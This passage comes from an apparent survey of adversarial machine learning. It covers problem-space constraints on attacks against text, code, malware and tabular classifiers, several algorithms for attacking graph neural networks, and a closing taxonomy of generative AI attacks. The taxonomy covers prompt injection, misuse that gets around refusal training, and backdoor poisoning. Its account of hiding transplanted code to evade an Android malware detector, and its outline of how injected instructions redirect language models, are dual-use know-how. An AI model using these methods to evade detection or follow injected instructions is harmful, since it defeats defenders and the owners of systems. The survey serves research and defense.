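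The same problem appears in later studies. The attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) did well on automatic measures, but when people checked a sample of its texts, only 7% had kept their meaning, while 63% had changed it and 30% made no sense. All the sampled texts came from a fact-checking task, and 96% targeted a model trained to resist attacks, so easier targets might have needed less drastic changes.

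The task also determines how much of the text's meaning an attack must preserve. In an example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), an attack replaced "Wednesday" with "Thursday" in a news story. The classifier had to identify the story's topic, so the true label stayed the same even though the day was now wrong. For a fact-checking model, the same change could turn a true claim into a false one. *LBA* (2026) tests the label directly by having ten volunteers judge whether altered film reviews are positive or negative. For a sentiment classifier, this test is more relevant than a general similarity rating, though it wouldn't show whether a review had become strange enough to arouse suspicion.

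### Feature space and problem space

An attacker can directly edit the words given to a text model, but a malware detector may take as input a list of features that another program has extracted from an app. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of possible feature lists the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. A function $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its features $x = \varphi(z)$.

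An attack in feature space looks for a change $\delta$ such that the model misclassifies $x + \delta$. The attacker still needs a real app with those features, and there is usually no way to run $\varphi$ backwards to get one. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on the real object:

- Available transformations: the attacker can make only certain changes, such as adding code but not removing it.
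- Preserved semantics: the altered object still does what the attacker needs. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers define this by a set of tests.
- Plausibility: the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the changes survive any cleaning that takes place before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

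Meeting these constraints usually changes other features as well. Code that calls a particular function may need extra libraries and parameters, each with features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, written $\eta$, so the detector actually receives

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta$$

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags any app with a total above 0. A malicious app scores 1.0, and the attacker wants to add a feature with a weight of −1.5. In feature space, the attack succeeds because the score falls to −0.5. But the code that produces the feature also brings in three other features, with weights of 0.4, 0.5 and −0.2. The real app therefore scores 0.2, and the detector still flags it. Such side effects can also help the attacker, but their effect is hard to predict.

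The four constraints make it easier to compare attacks on different kinds of objects. These are three of the earlier attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues describe:

| Attack | Transformation | What preserves the meaning or behaviour | Preprocessing | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Change characters or words | Similar-looking characters and words with similar meanings | Not considered | Small edits and a user study |
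| Identifying a program's author | Rewrite code by fixed rules | Rules that keep the program's behaviour | Ignores spaces and tabs, which a defender can easily standardise | A survey of developers |
| Windows malware detector | Add bytes at the end of the file | The original code is untouched | A defender could strip the extra bytes | Not considered |

A problem-space attack can exist only if there is a corresponding attack in feature space. The reverse doesn't hold, because there may be no real object with the required features. A feature-space test can therefore show that a detector is safe if it allows every change a real attacker could make. If its limits on changes are too tight, the test will miss real attacks.

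### Transplanting code into malware

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their framework on Drebin, the Android malware detector that Suciu and colleagues poisoned. Their attacker knows everything about the detector and only adds code. The attack has four steps:

1. Find the features that Drebin most strongly associates with harmless apps, and cut the code that produces them out of real harmless apps, along with everything that code depends on.
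2. Rank these pieces by how much each would lower the malicious app's score, including its side effects. Skip any piece that would add more than one new permission or a permission that Android lists as dangerous.
3. Choose pieces until the predicted score is low enough, then insert them behind conditions that are always false. The added code never runs, but a program that only reads the app can't easily tell.
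4. Check that the detector classifies the finished app as harmless.

The experiment used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a third of them for testing. Drebin detected 5,330 malicious apps in the test set. The attack produced an undetected version of every one that the code-editing software could process without crashing. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds.

The attack also succeeded every time against Sec-SVM, a version of Drebin that spreads its weights over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. Evading Sec-SVM requires changing more than 50 features on average. An earlier study limited its attacker to 20 changes, which would have made Sec-SVM look much safer than it is. One piece of transplanted code can add many features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

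The experiment is limited evidence of a practical threat. The attacker had perfect knowledge of Drebin, which analyses apps without running them, and the added code wouldn't evade a detector that monitors what an app does when it runs. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that their method preserves the malware's behaviour by design, but they tested this only by installing and starting each app on an emulator.

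This kind of check may not be enough. *DroidBreaker* (2026) reviews earlier attacks on Android detectors and concludes that none of them reliably tested whether the altered apps still worked as before, and that their published success rates are therefore too high. Researchers have also started to report attacks that alter feature lists separately from attacks that alter the apps themselves. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a benchmark with a track for each.

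A defender can sometimes exploit the attacker's constraints. If attackers can only add features, the defender can use a classifier in which no added feature lowers an app's malware score. Pierazzi and colleagues report that such classifiers exist for Windows malware but produce many false alarms and detect 13% less malware on average. An attacker might also get around this defense by moving a small piece of malicious code into a harmless app.

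### Renaming variables in source code

Models that analyse source code, for example to find bugs or identify a program's author, also process names that have no effect on what the program does. An attacker can rename the variable `total` to `zebra` throughout a program without changing how it runs, but a programmer who reads the code may become suspicious. The attack in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) is designed to avoid this by using new names that resemble the old ones.

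Larger changes don't necessarily cause more mistakes. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) compares changes to characters, words and whole statements on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Five of the six models were more robust to changes to statements, such as inserted code that does nothing, than to changes to words, such as renamed variables. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for models that repair programs, renames only one item per program to control the strength of the change, although renaming all of them would preserve the program's behaviour just as well.

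A defender could undo a renaming attack by replacing every name with a standard one before the model reads the code, but this lowers the model's accuracy because models learn a lot from names. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) measures how well models work out the types of values in a program after consistent renaming. OpenAI's o3 kept 64% of its original accuracy and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 62%, the best results among the models tested. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may rely less on names.

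Even careful renaming rules can break a program, so some researchers test each altered program. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 rewrites programs according to 28 instructions, and a rewritten program counts only if it passes a check that it still works.

### Limits on tables

A table presents a different problem, because each column has its own meaning and rules. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies that proposed attacks on models for tables, such as fraud detectors and credit scoring systems. They counted how many took various limits into account:

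| Limit | Example | Studies, out of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed columns | An applicant can't change their date of birth | 33 |
| Ranges and types | Age is a whole number from 0 to 120 | 38 |
| Interdependent columns | Total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit card debt | 28 |
| Plausibility | Income is consistent with declared expenses | 11 |
| Preserved meaning | A malicious file is still malicious | 6 |

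Fixed columns are the easiest limit to enforce, since the attack can leave them unchanged. An attack can also round values and clip them to the allowed range. Interdependent columns take more work. Suppose an applicant has a mortgage of €150,000 and a credit card debt of €10,000, for a total of €160,000. An attack designed for images might lower only the total, to €152,000, and a simple check would catch the error. Lowering the card debt to €2,000 as well makes the row consistent. Because the valid attack changes one more column than the invalid one, a limit on the number of changed columns would favour the invalid attack.

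In the review, 14 studies used handwritten rules of this kind and five extracted them automatically from data. Others relied on generative models to produce realistic rows. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a study in which up to 99% of rows from such models broke the rules.

Following the rules may make attacks harder. According to *CaFA* (2025), some earlier researchers found few successful attacks once they enforced the rules, and concluded that the rules make models more robust. The low success rates could also mean that their attacks were weak. CaFA first runs an attack designed for tables, then uses a logic solver to adjust the row until it follows the rules, while trying to keep the model's prediction wrong.

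The attacker also has to pay for each change. One way to write this limit is

$$\sum_j c_j(x_j, x'_j) \le B$$

where $c_j$ is the cost of changing column $j$ from $x_j$ to $x'_j$, and $B$ is what the attacker can afford. Paying off €8,000 of card debt costs €8,000, while leaving the debt off a form costs nothing unless the lender finds out. The literature has no agreed definition of cost. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 34 studies used a mathematical distance as an attack objective, although a short distance may be expensive or impossible in practice. Only one study measured success by the money that a bank would lose.

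Researchers also disagree about whether the true label has to stay the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing an applicant's status from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one column changes, but the applicant is now a greater risk, so a model is right to reject the loan. They also report the opposing view of Kireev and colleagues, who argue that an attack is a threat whenever the attacker gets what they want with a valid row, even if the true label has changed.

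Part of the disagreement may be about what the row describes. An applicant can change the row by finding a job, which makes them a better borrower, or by falsely claiming to have one, which does not. The resulting rows can be identical, so nobody can tell from the table alone whether the model has made a mistake.

Some experiments have no plausible attacker. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that researchers still test attacks on data about iris flowers and wine quality. *TabAttackBench* (2025) includes two wine datasets among its 11 and uses five attacks originally designed for images. Researchers can use these tests to compare methods, but can't learn much from them about whether somebody could profit from fooling a bank's model.

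### Problems with a known answer

For some problems, researchers can work out the correct answer after every change to the input. *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) studies neural networks that solve two such problems, satisfiability and the travelling salesperson problem.

In a satisfiability problem, the solver has to determine whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Consider the formula

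$$(v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \neg v_3) \land (v_1 \lor v_3)$$

Each bracket, called a clause, needs at least one true entry. Setting $v_1$ to true satisfies both clauses. An attacker who knows this can delete $v_2$ and $\neg v_3$ from the first clause, or add other entries. The formula will still have a solution as long as $v_1$ stays in both clauses. If a formula has no solution, deleting entries can't create one, as long as each clause keeps at least one entry.

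In the travelling salesperson problem, the solver looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Suppose the best route goes directly from city P to city Q, a distance of 10. The attacker adds a city Z that is 6 from P and 5 from Q, so visiting it on the way adds 6 + 5 − 10 = 1 to the route. If going through Z would add more than 1 between every other pair of cities, the new best route is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q.

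The correct answer can therefore change during the attack. Geisler and colleagues include this in the attacker's objective:

$$\max_{\tilde{x} \in G(x, Y)} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), \tilde{Y}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \tilde{Y} = h(\tilde{x}, x, Y)$$

Here $Y$ is the solution to the original problem $x$, $G(x, Y)$ is the set of permitted changes, and $h$ gives the solution $\tilde{Y}$ to the altered problem $\tilde{x}$. The attacker doesn't have to hide the changes, because every altered problem is valid and has a known answer. A budget only limits how far the altered problem can be from the original. By contrast, the limits on unnoticeable changes to a graph are partly a guess at whether the true class has stayed the same.

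Geisler and colleagues attacked NeuroSAT, a graph neural network from 2019 that predicts whether a formula has a solution. Changing 5% of a formula's entries reduced NeuroSAT's accuracy on formulas with solutions to below 20%, and changing 0.2% reduced it to below 50%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Training on altered formulas helped only a little, raising accuracy under attack from 50% to 54% on problems with 10 to 40 variables.

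These results are easier to interpret than those of most attacks on text or graphs, because each recorded error is certainly a mistake by the solver. They are less informative about security, because the purpose was to find weaknesses in the solvers and no particular attacker was involved.

### Which limits the general frameworks record

Neither the Berkeley nor the NIST taxonomy has a category for requirements that an altered program still run or that a table's columns still add up. Suciu and colleagues' leverage dimension covers features the attacker can't change, such as a date of birth, but not rules that connect several features. Biggio and Roli's set Φ can include all of these limits, but only if researchers specify them.

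Pierazzi and colleagues' framework is a more useful checklist for real objects. They note that earlier papers had mentioned its four constraints separately but had never identified them as a set. The list omits cost, which matters when an attacker has to pay off a debt or open an account. The word "capabilities" can also confuse readers, because Dyrmishi and colleagues use it for methods of computing an attack, such as following gradients, and treat the limits on changes as separate practical considerations.

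The NIST taxonomy puts two attacks on Android malware detectors in the same class because both are evasion attacks on integrity by an attacker who controls the test input. However, they change different parts of an app, which affects how a defender can stop them. One adds unused permissions to the file that lists the app's permissions, and a defender can defeat it by deleting unused permissions before classifying the app. The other transplants working code from harmless apps and is designed to survive that kind of cleaning.

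## How the attack is computed

A researcher who has stated an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability still has to find a change that works. In Biggio and Roli's formula, this means searching the set Φ of permitted inputs for the one that best serves the goal. For a graph or a text, Φ is usually far too large to try every input.

### The size of the search

Cora's 2,708 papers form about 3.67 million pairs. Flipping a pair means adding an edge if there is none and removing it if there is one. An attacker who may flip five pairs, all involving the same paper, has 2,707 pairs to choose from and about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> ways to choose five. Testing them all at a hundredth of a second each would take about 380,000 years.

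Wang and colleagues class this problem as NP-hard, which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly as the graph grows. In their version, each edge uses up a different amount of the attacker's limited budget. Even if each flip added a fixed amount to the loss, choosing the most damaging set would be the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. If every flip also used the same amount of the budget, the attacker could rank the flips and take the top five. But flips in a GNN don't add fixed amounts, because each new neighbour changes the average that all the others contribute to. NP-hardness also describes only the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular paper in Cora is hard to attack.

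Most attackers settle for a greedy search. They test each possible flip, keep the best one, and repeat until the budget runs out. Choosing five flips at one paper this way takes 13,525 tests, or a little over two minutes. Mujkanovic and colleagues use this method, which they call Greedy Brute Force, against single nodes. They also point out that the first three flips of a five-flip greedy attack can also serve as the attack for a budget of three.

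A greedy search can miss flips that only work together. Suppose flips a and b each raise the loss by 1, while c and d do nothing alone but raise it by 5 together. With a budget of two flips, the greedy attacker picks a and b and misses c and d. Neural networks can behave like this because a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero may stay at zero until two flips together make its input positive.

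### Scoring flips by gradient

The fast gradient attack (FGA) replaces thousands of tests with one gradient calculation. The attacker treats the entries of the adjacency matrix as if they could vary continuously and computes the slope of the loss $L$ for each of them. The estimated effect of flipping the pair $(u,v)$ is

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (1 - 2A_{uv}) \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{uv}}$$

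The bracket is 1 for a missing edge, which the attacker can only add, and −1 for an existing edge, which the attacker can only remove. In the version that Jin and colleagues describe, the attacker flips the best pair, recalculates the gradient on the altered graph and repeats. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe a single-step version, in which the attacker calculates the gradient once and flips all the best pairs together.

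The ranking can be wrong because the slope describes only the effect of changing a tiny fraction of an edge. In the earlier example, a node with a value of 0.5 has one +1 neighbour and one −1 neighbour, and the attacker wants to push the average of these three values, 0.167, below zero.

| Flip | Change in score predicted from the slope | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Add a −1 neighbour | −0.389 | −0.292 |
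| Remove the +1 neighbour | −0.278 | −0.417 |

Removing a neighbour does more damage than adding one, although the gradient suggests the opposite. Jin and colleagues describe a remedy called integrated gradients, in which the attacker averages the gradient at several points between no edge and a full edge. If only that one edge varies, the average approaches the true change, which is −0.417 for the removal. The attacker then needs several gradients for each pair of nodes, whereas FGA scores every pair from a single gradient.

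FGA requires the victim's parameters, or a surrogate trained on the same graph and labels. The attacker must also be able to flip the chosen pairs, but can easily leave forbidden pairs out of the ranking. The main limit is memory, because the attacker must store a slope for every entry of the matrix. That is about 7 million numbers for Cora and about 29 billion for a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers. Ngo and colleagues found that FGA needed more than 100 gigabytes on the larger network and ran out of memory.

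HotFlip, an attack on text classifiers from 2017, applies the same idea to characters and words. The model's input has one entry for each possible word at each position, with a 1 for the word that is there and a 0 for all the others. Replacing word $a$ with word $b$ at position $i$ changes two entries at once, so the estimated effect is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ib}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ia}}$$

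Suppose the slopes at the second word of "a good film" are −0.8 for "good", −0.3 for "fine" and 1.1 for "dull". Replacing "good" with "fine" scores −0.3 − (−0.8) = 0.5, and replacing it with "dull" scores 1.1 − (−0.8) = 1.9. A text of 100 words and a vocabulary of 30,000 give about 3 million possible replacements, and one gradient calculation is enough to rank them all. To change several words, the attacker can use a beam search, which keeps the best few partly altered texts at each step.

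HotFlip requires access to the model's gradients and the ability to edit the text. Its estimate is less accurate when the new word's embedding is far from the old one's. The score also doesn't measure whether a swap preserves meaning. In this example, "dull" scores highest because it reverses the review, so the attacker has to add separate constraints to rule out such words.

Some defenses make gradients useless without making the model safe. If a model deletes every edge between dissimilar nodes before predicting, the gradient for those edges is zero, so the attacker learns nothing about them. Mujkanovic and colleagues advise attackers to switch off such a filter, or replace it with a smooth approximation, while searching for changes, and then to test those changes on the complete model with the filter back on.

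### Nettack's linear surrogate

Nettack (Zügner and colleagues, 2018) poisons the training graph to make a retrained model misclassify one node $v_0$. The attacker avoids retraining for every candidate graph by using a surrogate model so simple that they can calculate the effect of a flip almost directly.

The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function between the layers. Its two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix $W$, and its scores for all nodes and classes are

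$$\hat{A}^2 X W$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with each node linked to itself and each edge scaled by its ends' numbers of neighbours. Squaring $\hat{A}$ passes information along two steps. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker trains the surrogate on the original graph and keeps $W$ fixed from then on.
2. The attacker lists the edges and features that are within reach and pass Nettack's tests for unnoticeable changes.
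3. For each option, the attacker calculates the best wrong class's score at $v_0$ minus the old class's score, as it would be after the change.
4. The attacker makes the change with the highest result and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.
5. The victim trains on the altered graph.

Step 3 is fast because $v_0$'s scores depend on only one row of $\hat{A}^2$, and most of that row is zero. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of the row in constant time when one edge changes, so the attacker never has to multiply the matrices again. Features are even easier. For a fixed wrong class $c$, adding word $i$ to node $u$ changes the margin by exactly

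$$[\hat{A}^2]_{v_0 u} \, \big(W_{ic} - W_{i c_{\text{old}}}\big)$$

If $u$ has an influence of 0.1 on the target, and "bayesian" has a weight of 1.2 for the wrong class and −0.3 for the old class, adding the word to $u$ raises the margin by 0.15.

The total running time grows in proportion to

$$\Delta \cdot |\mathcal{A}| \cdot (N \cdot t + D)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of nodes the attacker controls, $D$ is the number of features and $t$ is the number of nodes within two steps of the target. For a paper in Cora with 40 such nodes, a direct attack with five changes takes about 550,000 small updates.

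Nettack's attacker knows the whole graph and the training labels but not the victim's parameters. The attack has three weaknesses: its search is greedy, its surrogate can't represent effects that depend on nonlinear functions, and its fixed $W$ doesn't account for how the changes will alter training. It is also slow on large graphs. On the network of 169,343 papers, changing one edge for one target takes about 21 minutes, based on Ngo and colleagues' measurements.

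### Gradients through training

Metattack, the 2019 poisoning attack by Zügner and Günnemann, accounts for retraining. The attacker treats the graph as a setting of the training process, like the learning rate, and computes how a slight change to the graph would change the trained model.

Suppose the surrogate trains by gradient descent for $T$ steps with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A)$$

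Every step depends on $A$, so the final parameters $\theta_T$ do too. The attacker can differentiate through all the steps to get the meta-gradient of the quantity $L_{\text{atk}}$ that the attacker wants to raise:

$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T} \cdot \frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

The first term is the direct effect of an edge on the predictions, and an evasion attacker needs only this term. The second term is the edge's effect on the predictions through training.

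A model with one parameter shows how much the second term can matter. Let $\theta$ start at 0 and move halfway towards a number $g$ at each step, where $g$ rises by 1 if the attacker adds a certain edge. After one, two and three steps, that extra unit has raised $\theta$ by 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Suppose the edge directly raises the attacker's objective by 0.2, while each unit of $\theta$ lowers it by 2. The total effect after three steps is 0.2 − 2 × 0.875 = −1.55, so adding the edge hurts a poisoning attacker, even though it helps an evasion attacker, for whom $\theta$ is already fixed.

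As Jin and colleagues describe the method, the attacker multiplies each entry of the meta-gradient by $(1 - 2A_{uv})$, as in FGA, flips the highest-scoring pair that passes Nettack's tests, and repeats. The attacker retrains the surrogate before each flip. If an attack on Cora changes 263 edges and the surrogate trains for 100 steps each time, the attacker must run 26,300 training steps and backpropagate through each of them. This takes a lot of computation, but still far less than training a separate model for each of 3.67 million candidates at every flip.

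The attacker needs the training data and labels, and must be able to change edges across the graph before the victim trains. The meta-gradient is specific to the surrogate's training run, which may differ from the victim's. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the attack could become weaker when the surrogate trained with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, and stronger with plain gradient descent. When they transferred an evasion attack to the training data of a defended model called ProGNN, the changes worked only if the victim started training from the same random seed as the surrogate. They solved this by training several surrogates from different seeds and choosing one at random at each step of the attack.

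### Fractional edges

Projected gradient descent (PGD) was already a standard attack on images when researchers adapted it to graphs in 2019. Instead of committing to one flip at a time, the attacker gives every pair a number $S_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, which represents a partial flip, and adjusts all the numbers together:

1. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $S$ and moves every entry a short way along it.
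2. The attacker projects the result back into the permitted set, so that each entry is between 0 and 1 and the entries add up to at most Δ.
3. After many rounds, the attacker treats each entry as the probability of a flip and draws several random graphs.
4. The attacker discards the graphs that exceed the budget and keeps the most damaging of the rest.

If the entries in step 2 add up to more than the budget, the attacker subtracts the same amount from all of them and sets any negative results to zero. Suppose the budget is two flips and four entries are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, which add up to 2.5. Subtracting 0.133 leaves 0.767, 0.667, 0.567 and 0, which add up to 2. The random graphs then contain two flips on average, but 29% of them contain three, and the attacker must discard those.

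PGD updates all the entries together, so it can find combinations that a greedy search misses. Its weakness is the relaxation gap, the difference in loss between the best fractional solution and the best real graph. For example, if the loss is highest when an edge's value is 0.5 and low at 0 and 1, PGD may settle on 0.5, and rounding to either value will then do little damage.

Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend applying the tanh function to each node's margin, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score. Tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, which keeps the attack from wasting its budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. Raising the margin from −0.5 to 0.5 causes a new mistake and adds 0.92 to the objective. Raising it from 3 to 4, at a node that the model already misclassifies, adds only 0.004.

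PGD requires gradients from the victim or a surrogate, and the basic version assumes that the attacker may flip any pair. It can also attack a model that retrains. Jin and colleagues describe a version that alternates between updating the model's parameters and updating $S$, but Mujkanovic and colleagues report that this works less well than computing an evasion attack and training the victim on the result. They had more success with Meta-PGD, their combination of PGD and Metattack's meta-gradients, which often did more damage than Metattack's greedy choices.

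### Random blocks for large graphs

PGD has one variable for each pair of nodes. PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 papers, has 194 million pairs, and the network of 169,343 papers has 14.3 billion. Like FGA, PGD ran out of memory on the larger graph in Ngo and colleagues' tests.

PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent) is a 2021 method that works on only a small part of the matrix at a time. The attacker draws a random block of pairs, perhaps a million, and runs PGD's gradient and projection steps on those pairs alone. From time to time, the attacker replaces the pairs whose values have stayed near zero with newly drawn ones, so promising pairs accumulate in the block. At the end, the attacker draws whole flips at random, as in PGD.

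The memory the search needs depends on the block size, not the number of possible edges. The running time also hardly depends on the size of the graph. Ngo and colleagues' attack on 50 target nodes took 159 seconds on Cora and 174 seconds on PubMed, which has 53 times as many node pairs.

The attacker needs the same knowledge and permissions as for PGD but searches fewer of the pairs. A block of a million pairs is 0.007% of the pairs in the larger network, so 100 non-overlapping blocks would cover less than 1% of them. This may not matter much if thousands of flips are almost equally harmful, but if only a handful work, the attacker will probably never draw them.

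### Reinforcement learning

An attacker who can't compute gradients can still learn from the victim's predictions. Dai and colleagues' 2018 attack, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a strategy by trial and error. Jin and colleagues describe its parts:

- The state is the current graph and the target node.
- An action adds or removes one edge.
- The attack ends after $m$ actions. The reward is then 1 if the victim misclassifies the target and −1 if it doesn't, and there is no reward before the end.

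The attacker trains a function $Q(s,a)$ to predict the final reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. In its simplest form, the update after each action is

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the second term is zero once the attack has ended. This can solve the problem of flips that only work together. If flips c and d fool the model as a pair, the attacker first learns that d is worth 1 once c is in place. The update then passes this value back to c, even though c achieves nothing alone.

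Cora has 3.67 million pairs of nodes, and choosing among all of them at every step would make learning very slow. The attacker therefore chooses the first node from 2,708 options and then the second from the remaining 2,707.

The attacker needs enough queries to train $Q$ and permission to change the relevant edges, but doesn't need the victim's parameters or confidence scores. Training is difficult when success is rare. If 1% of random attempts succeed, about 99 of the first 100 rewards will be −1, which gives little information about which flips were nearly right. The method allows the attacker to add edges, but Dai and colleagues only deleted them in their node classification experiments.

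### Bandit search

Wang and colleagues' attacker tries to estimate the gradient from the class probabilities the victim returns for the target node, without training a separate strategy. The method comes from research on bandit problems, in which a gambler has to learn by playing which slot machine pays best. The attacker may flip up to $B$ of the target's edges and minimises the loss $L$, which here is the true class's probability minus that of the most probable wrong class.

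The attacker keeps a vector $v$ with one entry for each node that the target might gain or lose as a neighbour. All entries start at zero. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction $u$ of length 1 and add a small multiple of it to $v$, giving $v + \delta u$.
2. Set the $B$ largest entries to 1 and the others to 0, and query the victim with the corresponding flips.
3. Use the resulting loss to estimate the gradient as $\hat{g} = \frac{N}{\delta} L u$.
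4. Move $v$ by $-\eta \hat{g}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and project it back into the permitted set.

It may seem strange that one query can reveal a gradient. With only one possible flip, $u$ is either +1 or −1, and the average of the two estimates is

$$\frac{L(v+\delta) - L(v-\delta)}{2\delta}$$

This is the standard approximation to a slope. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over many rounds points in the right direction.

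An older method, zeroth-order optimisation, changes each entry separately and needs 2$N$ queries per round, or 5,416 for Cora. The bandit attack needs one query per round, and Wang and colleagues limited it to 50 in total by default. In their 2022 experiments, the reinforcement-learning attack needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries as the bandit attack to reach a similar success rate.

Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the attacker's regret. Regret is the total loss over $T$ queries minus the loss that the best fixed set of flips would have achieved. The bound grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}\,T^{3/4}$, so the bound on average regret per query shrinks as $T$ increases. But the proof assumes a convex loss, one with a single valley, and they acknowledge that the real loss often isn't convex. The bound is also weak for realistic numbers of queries. For Cora and 50 queries, $\sqrt{N}/T^{1/4}$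 is about 20, while a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. Reducing the ratio to 0.1 would take about 70 billion queries.

Rounding is a more serious problem. Once $v$ has $B$ clearly largest entries, adding or subtracting a tiny $\delta u$ gives the same flips and the same loss, so the difference in the formula disappears. The published settings for Cora are $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\eta = 10^{-4}$. With these, a loss of 0.5 produces a step about 135,000 units long, although the projection then returns every entry to between 0 and 0.3. The new $v$ therefore depends almost entirely on the latest random direction rather than on earlier queries. Wang and colleagues report better results than random flips on every dataset, but it is doubtful that gradient estimation explains them.

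### Whether strategy is an axis of its own

Biggio and Roli derive the attack strategy from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, whereas graph researchers often classify attacks by algorithm. For example, *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) has a "Strategy" column with entries such as checking gradients, reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms. A separate column records what the attacker changes, such as edges or node features.

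On graphs, attackers can only approximate the solution to the search problem, and two approximations may choose different flips. A defender who has tested a model against one algorithm therefore can't assume that the model will withstand another, even if the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability are the same. Biggio and Roli's view would be enough if attackers could solve the problem exactly, because every exact method would do the same damage.

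The attacker's knowledge limits which algorithms they can use but doesn't determine which one they choose. FGA needs gradients, which can come from the victim model or from a surrogate. This is why Jin and colleagues list FGA and PGD as white-box attacks, while Ngo and colleagues, who run both with surrogates, call them gray-box.

The classes of algorithm also overlap. Sun and colleagues list Nettack as an "incremental attack" and have a separate entry for "surrogate model", though Nettack also uses a surrogate. Ngo and colleagues describe Nettack as gradient-based, while Mujkanovic and colleagues call it gradient-free. Both descriptions have some basis, since Nettack scores edges by calculating the result of the whole flip and scores features with an exact gradient. It would be more informative to record how the attacker scores a change, how many changes the attacker considers together,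 and whether the attacker takes retraining into account.

### The same attacker at very different cost

Ngo and colleagues timed several methods under their gray-box threat model, with one flipped edge per target. The first two numeric columns give the total time for 50 targets, and the last gives the approximate time for one.

| Method | Cora, 50 targets | PubMed, 50 targets | Network of 169,343 papers, one target |
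|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 0.36 seconds | 13.68 seconds | Out of memory |
| Nettack | 19.72 seconds | 423.84 seconds | 21 minutes |
| PGD | 110.86 seconds | 4,114.65 seconds | Out of memory |
| PR-BCD | 159.17 seconds | 173.83 seconds | 13 seconds |

On PubMed, PGD took about 300 times as long as FGA, with a similar success rate against a GCN. Both attackers have the same goal, knowledge and capability, so most frameworks would put them in the same class.

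A budget of one flip is an unfavourable test for PGD because its advantage is being able to coordinate several flips. With five flips per target, FGA took 59 seconds and PGD took 3,689 seconds, so the ratio of their running times fell to about 62. The times also depend on the code and the hardware, which here included graphics cards with 44 gigabytes of memory.

Computing power limits the attacker, as the number of edges or queries does, and could reasonably be stated as part of the attacker's capability. An attack that takes an hour to compute is practical for someone who wants to poison a graph once, but not for someone who has to choose a payment in real time for a fraud detector to classify.

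## Attacks that fall into several classes or none

Attacks as different as FGA and PGD can share a class, and a single attack can belong to several. For example, adding an edge to a graph used for transductive learning may be both evasion and poisoning. An attack on fairness doesn't clearly violate either integrity or availability. Attacks on language models have added many more cases that fit several classes or don't clearly fit any.

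### The index for generative AI

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for generative AI adds misuse to the three familiar goals. In a misuse attack, someone gets around the system owner's technical restrictions, such as training that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. The chatbot's answer may be accurate. Whether a request is an attack depends on the owner's rules, so the same request could be misuse of one company's model and normal use of another's.

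The taxonomy also adds a capability called resource control, the power to change documents, web pages or other material that a model reads while it works. This matters for prompt injection, in which an attacker makes a language model follow the wrong instructions. The attack works because the model's input usually combines the application developer's instructions with text from less trusted people, and the model has no separate channel for each. The attacker is the system's own user in direct prompt injection and a third party in indirect prompt injection.

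Four classes appear under more than one goal in the index for generative AI:

| Attack class | Availability | Integrity | Privacy | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (.018) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect prompt injection (.015) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data poisoning (.013) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Backdoor poisoning (.023) | No | Yes | Yes | No |

These four classes account for 11 of the index's 20 entries, so the index has only 13 different classes. Vassilev and colleagues say they repeat a class when the same technique can serve different goals. For example, an attacker who can give a model instructions might make it lie, reveal private data or stop answering.

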